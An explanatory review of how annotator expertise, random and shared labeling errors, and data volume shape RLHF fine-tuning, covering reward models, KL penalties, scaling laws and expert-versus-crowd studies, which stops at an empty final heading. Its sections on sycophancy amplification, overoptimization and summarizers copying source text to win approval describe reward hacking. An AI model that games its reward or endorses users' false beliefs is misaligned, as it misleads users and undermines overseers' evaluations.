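# Annotator expertise, feedback quality and diminishing returns in model fine-tuning

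## How human judgments are used to train a model

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or judgments, so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of merely continuing text. Much of this material comes from annotators, who write example answers or judge the model's own. Some annotators are crowdworkers, whom developers hire through open platforms without proof that they know the subject, often for a few dollars. Others are experts with tested or certified knowledge, and some of them cost hundreds of dollars an hour. How much this difference affects the finished model depends on how developers use the annotators' judgments.

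### From one prompt to a trained model

Training on human judgments usually has three stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains them with a question from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on model answers. The user asks whether the model knows who the president of South Africa is.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person writes a good answer to a prompt and the developer trains the model to imitate it. Good answers take time to write, and there is no single correct text for qualities such as tone or politeness. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

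The second stage therefore uses comparisons. In the PRISM example, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, and the annotator preferred this answer. The two answers and the annotator's choice make up a preference pair. An annotator who knew that Zuma had left office and one who just liked the longer, more careful reply would have produced the same label, though they might have chosen differently if the careful reply had been wrong. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be incorrect.

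From many thousands of such pairs the developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. It is normally a language model whose last layer, the one that picks words, the developer has swapped for one that outputs a number. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

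Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the formula yields 1/(1 + 0.223), a probability of about 82% that an annotator prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would yield the same 82%, because only the gap counts. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the actual choice. Here it is 0.20 if the annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer and 1.70 if the annotator chose the Zuma answer. A mistaken label goes through the same calculation and moves the gap in the wrong direction.

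In the third stage, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although no human needs to judge anything in this last stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early landmark of the method, with the help of about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine model answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reinforcement-learning stage then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Annotators preferred the answers of the resulting model with 1.3 billion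 parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. With so few people shaping the model, a habit they shared could also reach every answer it gave.

Developers now usually repeat these stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes developers continually updating the preference data and the reward model. Some skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs and depends just as much on the annotators' labels.

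### How far training moves the model

A reward model is most trustworthy on answers that resemble the ones annotators compared, so developers measure how much training has changed the language model, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the trained model produces, they divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the two models are identical. If every answer the trained model produced were ten times as probable as under the starting model, it would be about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. During reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which discourages the model from producing very different text for a slightly higher score.

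Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without further training. The developer samples N answers from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the top one. The divergence from the starting model depends only on N and equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They list divergences of 1.2 for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512. Their two main reinforcement-learning models had diverged much further, to 14 and 18.

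Those figures do not mean that the reward model brought three times as much benefit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar effect, and it advises against comparing different methods by this measure. The measure is informative within one method. As optimization against an imperfect reward model increased, true quality, which a larger reward model scored in place of people, first rose and then fell, a pattern the paper calls overoptimization. A model that stops improving may therefore have been trained too much against its reward model, and researchers have to rule this out before they blame the annotators.

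### Who annotates, and under what conditions

The people who give human feedback differ widely. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, recruited native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree through the platform Prolific and admitted those who judged nine out of ten easy pairs correctly. This test screens out careless annotators but doesn't establish knowledge of fields such as medicine or law, so those who pass still count as crowdworkers. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, used in-house staff trained on the study's own guidelines, with three people rating each item. A more experienced team separately labeled 210 of the items to provide gold labels, the labels a study treats as correct, and the regular staff matched them 91% of the time on average. Both projects collected judgments for evaluation, but developers can recruit annotators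 in the same ways to collect training data.

Specialists labeled the parts of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open training set of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, that cover science and mathematics (12%), programming (22%) and languages other than English (20%). The rest is general. Users of chat products also annotate when they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two replies. AI models can annotate at far greater scale, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the trained model may inherit the judge's biases. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know how the latest models balance human and AI preferences. Developers still hire people. Anthropic describes engaging workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 documentation reproduced by ConductAtlas,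 a site that records companies' published policies.

After choosing annotators, developers must decide what instructions to give them, how to check their labels and how to combine several labels on one item. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right choices depend on the annotators' role. Annotators may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide, supply evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Expertise matters most when they supply evidence about a technical fact. For example, a pharmacist's opinion is better evidence than a layperson's about a dosage, but not about whether a joke is offensive.

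Working conditions can affect feedback quality as much as credentials do. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of output, trained annotators on shared examples with immediate feedback on some of them, and answered questions in a chat room. Annotators also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would have missed. In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of how researchers measure agreement, James (2026) notes that flat pay per item, by contrast, rewards speed over accuracy. An expert with two minutes could well do worse than a layperson with an hour and a search engine. A study that compares experts with crowdworkers therefore isolates the effect of knowledge only if both groups get the same time, tools and instructions.

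The company that supplies the annotators may also affect their judgments. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from Scale AI tended to give strong verdicts, while those from a second company, Translated, tended to give hedged ones. The paper suggests that a difference in training may be the cause, but this is uncertain because the two companies also handled different material.

### Random and systematic error

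Random errors are labeling mistakes that are independent of one another. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), which treats labeling as a form of measurement, describes a hypothetical annotator who is tired or distracted and marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true in one session and false in the next. Other annotators are unlikely to mislabel the same claim, so such mistakes average out over many labels.

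Systematic errors are mistakes that annotators share and that err in the same direction, so more labels of the same kind do not remove them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports an early case from OpenAI, where models were trained to write summaries on 60,000 human labels. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. This partly explains the copying, but not why annotators so strongly preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. The researchers suspected that some annotators were checking for copying because it is a quick way to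 confirm accuracy. Another 60,000 labels gathered in the same way would probably have reinforced the copying.

Judging those summaries took no specialist knowledge, so the problem was the instructions and the incentive to work fast. A lack of knowledge can have the same effect. In another of Chew and colleagues' examples, one annotator twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, while a colleague with medical expertise accepts it both times. The other annotators can outvote this mistake if only one person in the pool has the gap, but a vote may confirm it if nobody has medical training.

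Real labels contain both kinds of error. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Where they had several, the majority vote of three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, against 72% for one annotator. If the annotators' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have matched it 81% of the time. Some of the shortfall probably comes from comparisons that were hard for everyone, and some from inconsistency in the researchers' own choices, since they agreed with one another on only 73% of a comparable set.

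### Agreement and correctness

Most items have no gold label, so developers often check whether annotators agree instead. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Having fewer options inflates it, because two people who guess at random between two options agree half the time. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of comparisons among four summaries, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers on the later summarization project reached 73% with two options, where guessing gives 50%. A simple correction subtracts chance agreement and divides by the largest possible gain over chance. This gives nearly equal scores of 0.47 for the first group and 0.46 for the second.

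Cohen's kappa applies this correction using each annotator's own habits:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The adjustment can be drastic. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of cues in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, two annotators looked for cues that trigger the "bandwagon effect", the tendency to adopt a view because others seem to hold it. They agreed on 45 of 50 articles, or 90%. But one had marked only three articles and the other four, and two people marking at random at those rates would agree 87% of the time, so kappa is only 0.23. The counts imply that their marks overlapped on only one article. For more than two annotators, or when some labels are missing, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance in a similar way.

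High agreement, even after correction, shows that annotators are consistent, not that they are right. James observes that biased guidelines can raise agreement, that tight deadlines can do so by encouraging superficial judgments, and that a homogeneous group of experts may agree closely while amplifying a shared bias. In Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT project, the screened annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group hired without the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so agreement alone would suggest that screening did harm. Judging correctness requires an outside standard, such as a known answer, a program that passes its tests, or a judge with more knowledge or time.

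Even when we know how accurate the labels are, we don't necessarily know how training on them will affect the model. Does training on experts' judgments produce a better model than training on crowdworkers' judgments, if both groups have the same time and tools and supply the same number of labels? Does cheap feedback stop improvement early or only slow it? Does it teach the model the annotators' shared mistakes, as the copying summarizers suggest it can? At what point are more labels, or more training on existing labels, no longer worth the money?

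## What theory predicts about wrong labels and about more labels

In theory, whether cheap feedback stops a model's improvement or only slows it depends mostly on whether annotators make their mistakes independently. If they do, extra labels can compensate for any error rate below one half, though this sometimes takes a great many labels. When annotators share the same mistakes, the model learns those mistakes more reliably as it gets more labels.

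### Majority votes

Suppose three annotators judge the same pair of answers, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such annotators, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven, 92.2%.

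Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) used this calculation in *Get Another Label?* to study when developers should pay for several labels on one item. Online platforms had just made labels from non-experts cheap. If each annotator is right 90% of the time, a majority of three is already right 97.2% of the time, so more votes can add little. Voting lowers accuracy when annotators are right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%.

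Mixing strong and weak annotators can also waste the strong ones. By the formula Sheng and colleagues give for three unequal annotators, a majority vote among people who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best annotator alone. Weighting the votes by accuracy would only match the best annotator in this case, because the correct weights let that person overrule the other two together.

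A developer can also spend the money on labeling new items. Sheng and colleagues compared this with relabeling existing items by adding artificial mistakes to 12 standard datasets and training decision trees on the results. On one dataset, where labels were 60% accurate and the developer already had 100 examples, relabeling those examples improved the trees faster than labeling new ones. With 50 examples and labels that were 80% accurate, labeling new examples eventually produced better trees. When an unlabeled example cost three times as much as a label and labels were 60% accurate, buying five labels per example beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. The artificial mistakes were independent and equally likely on every item, but the researchers expected real annotators to make correlated mistakes and to find some items harder than others.

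### The price of random errors

Training averages over mistakes even when each item has only one label, because many items bear on the same pattern. Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1 and an annotator flips it at random with probability e. The recorded label is then, on average, (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e times the correct one, so an error rate of 20% leaves 60% of the signal. The chance variation in an average of n labels shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the developer needs about n/(1 − 2e)² noisy labels for the weakened signal to stand out as clearly as it would with n clean ones.

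| Error rate | Signal left | Labels needed per clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

Wrong labels do little harm when the error rate is low, but the harm grows steeply as the rate rises. An expert who errs 5% of the time is as useful as about five crowdworkers who err 30% of the time, before accounting for pay.

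The rule also suggests that voting is a poor use of labels when new items are free. If three annotators with a 30% error rate vote on one pair, the resulting label has a 21.6% error rate and is worth about 0.32 of a clean label. If each of them judges a different pair, the three labels are together worth 0.48 of a clean label. Preference pairs are cheap to produce because a model writes the answers, so this supports Stiennon and colleagues' decision to collect one label for most comparisons. The rule assumes that the learner averages efficiently over its examples. Decision trees can instead fit individual wrong labels, which may be why relabeling sometimes worked better than labeling new examples in the 2008 experiments, even when new examples were free.

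*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a version of the rule for direct preference optimization. Random label flips make ordinary training underestimate how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In the earlier example, the Ramaphosa answer led by 1.5 points, so an annotator had an 82% chance of choosing it. If 20% of labels flip, that chance falls to 69% and the fitted lead shrinks to 0.8 points. The paper's correction calculates the penalty for each pair twice, once with the recorded label and once with the label reversed. It multiplies the first penalty by 1 − e, where e is the share of labels flipped, subtracts e times the second, and divides the result by 1 − 2e. On average, this equals the penalty that clean labels would have produced.

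With this correction, they showed that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by an amount of order

(1 / (1 − 2e)) × √(d/n)

where n is the number of preference pairs and d is the number of parameters being trained. Keeping this bound fixed as e rises requires n to grow by 1/(1 − 2e)², as in the simple derivation. The proof assumes that flips are independent, that every label has the same chance of flipping, and that the developer knows this chance, which must be below one half. It also assumes a simplified model, in which training adjusts only something like the last layer, and a starting model that already produces a sufficiently varied range of answers. Human annotators clearly violate the assumption of a constant rate. Mistakes that cluster on near-ties cost less than the rule predicts, since either answer would do. Mistakes that cluster on fluent but false answers cost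 more.

Similar mathematics applies when a person or a program marks single answers as right or wrong during reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The signal shrinks by a factor

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

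where the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. If both equal e, then J is again 1 − 2e. In their model, wrong answers die out whenever J is above zero, nothing improves when J is zero, and the model learns to be wrong when J is negative. Noise with a positive J therefore affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

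Slower learning can still look like a ceiling to a developer who stops training when progress slows. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually falls with the square of training time, so training ten times as long cuts it a hundredfold. If the checker rejects even a small fixed share of right answers, the same extra training cuts it only tenfold. This happens because the algorithm divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers. When nearly all answers are right and the checker is perfect, the spread is tiny, so the division magnifies the correction from rare mistakes. Wrongly rejected answers keep the spread wide, which weakens that correction.

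With a penalty on KL divergence, random errors can worsen the final result as well as slow learning. They multiply the useful part of the reward by J but leave the penalty unchanged. At an error rate of 20%, J is 0.6, so the penalty weighs about 1.7 times as much relative to the reward, and the best trade-off between the two is closer to the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, similarly concludes that random errors mostly slow learning but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty applies.

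### Errors that annotators share

Annotators who are right 70% of the time on average can be more accurate on some items than on others. For example, they might be right 80% of the time on three quarters of the items, but only 40% of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads them. A majority vote of three annotators raises overall accuracy to 76.0%, and a vote of eleven raises it to 80.3%. With more annotators than that, accuracy falls back toward 75%, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on the misleading items, and a very large panel gets all of them wrong.

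Correlation between annotators has a similar effect. If the errors of any two annotators have correlation c, averaging n annotators reduces chance variation as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. This effective number approaches 1/c as n grows. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth about two independent votes. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.44, and a hundred equally correlated judges would be worth only 2.3 votes. Human annotators may be correlated too, but we can't infer how strongly from the figure for AI judges.

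Training makes errors that annotators share more damaging than their frequency suggests. A model can learn that annotators like a certain phrase, a confident tone or agreement with the user, and then produce more of it, but it cannot learn to exploit an annotator's momentary lapse because nothing in the answer predicts it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false. They assumed unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, so neither a shortage of labels nor a badly fitted reward model causes the effect in their analysis.

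A standard result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is that the ideal trained model's probability for each answer is the original probability times exp(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is one divided by the weight of the penalty. A behavior, such as agreeing with a false belief, therefore becomes more common exactly when its covariance with exp(βr) under the starting model is positive, meaning that answers with the behavior have a higher average exp(βr) than answers without it.

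Training can turn a mild annotator preference into nearly universal model behavior. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and annotators prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference means a reward gap of about 0.5. If the answers differ in no other way, training with penalty weight β multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(0.5/β). Endorsement rises from 20% to 29% with a weight of 1, to 65% with a weight of 0.25, and to 97% with a weight of 0.1. Best-of-N selection has the same effect. Picking the top-scoring of 16 answers yields an endorsing answer whenever there is at least one, which is also 97% of the time. A million more labels from the same annotators would only make the estimate of that 62% more precise.

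The amplification depends on how mixed the starting model's answers are, so if the model almost never endorses the false belief, weak optimization will amplify it only slightly. Even when most annotators favor agreement, agreement may not earn a higher reward on average. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry formula fits, the reward gap depends on the average log-odds across pairs that compare an endorsing answer with a correcting one. A few pairs in which annotators overwhelmingly reject the endorsing answer can therefore outweigh many in which they slightly prefer it.

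The researchers tested whether such gaps exist in practice using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection increased endorsement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. This confirms that optimization amplifies the gap, but not that annotators caused it, because a reward model can also become biased by generalizing imperfectly.

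Annotators might prefer answers that endorse the user's view for two plausible reasons, and expertise addresses only one of them. An annotator who shares the user's misconception will think the endorsing answer is correct, while one who knows the subject would not. But an annotator may also favor an answer because it feels supportive, and a specialist could do this as easily as anyone else. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as when users of a chat product rate its replies, but they did not test this.

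### Overoptimization with correct labels

Overoptimization can occur even if annotators make no mistakes. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized against the smaller models. Because the gold model's scores defined which answer was better, every label was correct, so any fall in the gold score came from the smaller model's failure to reproduce the gold model's judgments everywhere.

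Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the one in the discussion of sycophancy. The α term describes the initial gain, and the β term how that gain erodes. For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the β term cancels half of the gain from the α term. The gain eroded more slowly with larger reward models.

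Their explanation of the two terms matches the difference between random and systematic error. Suppose the smaller model's score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score selects partly for luck, so the true gain is the apparent gain multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. The true gain still rises with the apparent gain, so this kind of noise cannot make true quality peak. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, where a pattern that used to hold no longer does. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, and the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

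Fresh labels on the model's new answers should counter this second problem. If developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model k times during training, the fitted curve implies a final score higher by βd ln k. This assumes that the constants stay the same between rounds, which the experiment did not check. Starting with more labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, while going over the same labels four times instead of once had no effect on overoptimization. But the relationship with the number of labels was too irregular for the researchers to fit a formula. They also noted that their design leaves out the mismatch between what annotators choose and what people want.

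### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied a formula four years later. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the true gain over the starting model grows roughly like

√(min(ln M, K))

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Additional optimization is unreliable when there are few comparisons to guide it, and when the divergence budget is small, the model cannot change enough to use the information in the comparisons.

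The formula comes from a stylized model of alignment as a search for good answers. There is a large stock of possible answers, and the true quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers suitable. Annotators compare M pairs, which the developer chose without knowing the answers' quality or which prompt would come up. The trained model then sees the prompt and picks a suitable answer. In this setting, no method whatsoever can achieve an average gain greater than

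σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof consists of two separate limits, the first of which concerns divergence. The starting model picks answers without regard to quality, so its average gain is zero. A general inequality from information theory limits the average gain of any model within divergence K of the starting model to at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Excellent answers are rare under the starting model, so a model must diverge a lot from it to produce them often.

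The second limit is the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer has no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is only average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit a given prompt. Even if the labels gave the exact quality of these answers, the model could do no better than pick the best one. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Returns diminish because normal distributions have thin tails, so the best answer in a much larger pool is only slightly better.

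A developer can come close to these limits by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing each one with every other. A million comparisons would cover about 1,414 answers. With perfect labels, these comparisons give a complete ranking, and the model picks the highest-ranked suitable answer, or the highest in a random subset if the divergence budget is tight. Because ln √M is half of ln M, the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2 when both M and K are large. With noisy labels, the developer ranks answers by the share of comparisons they won. Each answer is compared many times, so independent mistakes average out and the gain keeps the same form.

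If K is large enough not to matter, √(ln M) is 2.63 for one thousand comparisons, 3.04 for ten thousand, 3.39 for a hundred thousand and 3.72 for a million. Successive tenfold increases thus raise the gain by 15%, 12% and 10%, or 41% overall. If K is only 5, the formula gives 2.24 at all four sizes, so the extra comparisons add nothing. For a hundred thousand comparisons, the useful divergence budget is about 11.5, or less if few of the compared answers are relevant to any one prompt.

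Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chat conversations, generated 600 answers to each with a small language model, and paired the answers to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each reward model to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score reached as the number of answers varied.

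For the smallest reward model with clean labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score across ten training runs, while √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. This is strong evidence against steady returns to additional labels. It is much weaker evidence for √(ln M) over ln M, which explained 99.0%. When the researchers added noise to the labels, ln M fitted the smallest model slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%. The square root of ln M had a statistically significant advantage over ln M for the two larger models with clean labels, but not for the smallest model with clean or noisy labels.

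The two curves are hard to tell apart because both are almost straight over the range tested. They also have similar practical implications. If a developer fits each curve to the scores at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square-root version predicts that buying a hundred times as many labels would add another 59% of the improvement seen so far, and the plain logarithm predicts 74%.

In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's choice. This was a milder test than the error rate suggests, because the mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry formula and so were common when two answers were nearly equal and rare when one was far better. Careless annotators who flipped a third of all labels regardless of how close the two answers were would do more damage. By the earlier rule, a uniform error rate of 33.6% would multiply the number of labels needed by about nine.

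The experiment also varied the number of prompts along with the number of labels, because each prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. The measured benefit of more labels therefore includes the benefit of more varied prompts, and more labels on the same prompts might help less. The researchers also used the gold scores to choose the best amount of selection, and a real developer doesn't have those scores. Finally, reward models generalize from answers they have seen to new ones, whereas the theory treats the quality of every uncompared answer as unknown, apart from the overlap that p represents. The good fit suggests that the theory captures something real, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism.

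The researchers did not use human labels, introduce systematic error or actually train a policy. The first two omissions are closely connected, because the gold model both supplied the labels and defined what counted as correct. Instead of training the model, they only selected or reweighted answers it had already written. Reinforcement learning can push a model toward answers it would otherwise hardly ever produce, and Gao and colleagues expect reward models to fail on those answers.

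In a simple extension of the theory, systematic error would change the predictions a great deal. Suppose annotators consistently judge a perceived quality that has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, and both are normally distributed. More comparisons help the developer find answers with higher perceived quality, but each standard deviation gained raises true quality by only 0.8 standard deviations. A million comparisons would then yield a gain in true quality of 0.8 × 3.72 = 2.97 standard deviations. Annotators whose judgments track true quality perfectly would yield 3.04 with ten thousand, so in this example a hundredfold increase in labels doesn't quite make up for the shared error.

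Random error looks almost harmless by comparison. An error rate of 20% makes a hundred thousand labels worth about 36,000 clean ones, which lowers √(ln M) from 3.39 to 3.24, a loss of less than 5%. This is only a rough guide, because it combines two results whose proofs rest on different assumptions. But it suggests that when data are plentiful, developers should worry far more about annotators' consistent errors than about their random ones.

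### What rankings cannot reveal

Even perfect annotators may not convey enough through comparisons alone, because a ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering questions, and further training as teaching it which strategy to use for which question. The model can't always identify the best strategy for a question in advance, so it must often use one strategy for a group of questions that look alike to it.

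Suppose three questions look alike, and the model must choose strategy A, B or C for all of them. The table, adapted from an example in the paper, shows the true value of each strategy's answers in two possible cases.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, first case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| C, second case | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

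In both cases, a perfect annotator ranks the answers A, C, B on the first two questions and B, C, A on the third. But C is the best strategy in the first case and the worst in the second. Because the rankings are identical, collecting more of them cannot distinguish the two cases. Standard RLHF behaves here like a voting system called the Borda count, in which a strategy earns a point for each rival it beats on each question. A earns four points, C three and B two, so training favors A. In the first case, this means training favors a strategy that fails completely on a third of the questions over one that is always nearly as good as the best answer.

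Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any pretrained model and any method of learning from noiseless rankings, there is some assignment of true values for which the best achievable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The result requires possible questions to far outnumber both the categories the model can recognize and the strategies. It concerns the worst case, so we can't infer from it how much a typical training run loses.

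Inconsistency among annotators can help. If they choose the better answer 95% of the time in one comparison and only 55% of the time in another, the percentages show how much the answers differ in value, and the Bradley-Terry formula relies on this. But it works only if annotators' inconsistency depends on the size of the difference in a way the developer knows. Annotators who always recognize the better answer, however slight its advantage, provide no information about the size of the difference. Zhao and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for reasoning tasks, and prove that a different but equally natural link between value and choice leaves the problem unsolved.

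They suggest that this affects backtracking, in which a model stops to check and revise its own reasoning. Backtracking is often unnecessary on a particular question, but it protects against mistakes across many questions, much like strategy C. In a small experiment on 50 questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with one that did not, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose as an annotator would. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Human annotators might choose differently, but even experts could easily prefer the tidier of two correct answers.

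Most of the difficulty goes away if annotators provide a little information about magnitude, for example by flagging especially bad answers or rating how strongly they prefer one answer to another. In the theory, the number of such ratings needs to grow only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies to keep the loss within a constant factor. However, the ratings must be reliable, and those in *HelpSteer3-Preference* varied with the company that supplied the annotators.

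## Studies in which experts and crowdworkers judge the same answers

The theory doesn't specify how many mistakes crowdworkers share, or whether experts share fewer. The most direct way to find out is to have both groups label the same items and count how often their labels differ. This is cheap and requires no training run, but researchers can't tell which group is right without an independent check. They also need to know how often members of the same group differ, because a gap between experts and crowdworkers means little if two experts differ just as much.

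### Pooled labels on everyday language tasks

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues made an early case for pooling labels from non-experts. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to collect ten labels for each item in five tasks that experts had already labeled. Workers rated the emotions in news headlines, rated how similar two words were, decided whether one sentence followed from another, decided which of two events came first, and chose the right sense of the word "president". The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

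Across six emotions, one expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, compared with 0.42 for one non-expert. Averaging the ratings of four non-experts raised this to 0.59. The number of non-experts needed to match one expert ranged from two for anger to nine for surprise, and even ten were not enough for fear. In a separate task, judging whether one sentence followed from another, the majority vote of ten non-experts matched the expert label 89.7% of the time, compared with 91% and 96% agreement among experts on different parts of the data.

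For the word "president", the crowd's majority differed from the expert label on only one of 177 items. The expert label was wrong because it classed an Egyptian president as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers had rejected it. If the researchers had treated expert labels as correct, they would have counted this as a crowd error.

They also trained a simple emotion classifier on 100 headlines. For five of the seven ratings (six emotions and an overall positive or negative score), one set of non-expert labels produced a better classifier, on average, than one expert's labels. The researchers suggest this happened because several workers contributed to each non-expert set, so no individual's habits dominated it. The result is modest evidence for spreading work among more people, since both kinds of classifier were weak (average correlations of 0.14 and 0.12 with expert ratings),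 but it doesn't show that laypeople judge emotions better.

All five tasks required little more than an ordinary command of English. Many of the workers' errors probably came from haste or personal habit, and averaging removes such errors. Snow and colleagues gained a further 3 to 4 percentage points on two tasks by using expert-labeled examples to estimate each worker's reliability and weighting the votes accordingly.

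### Translation and medicine

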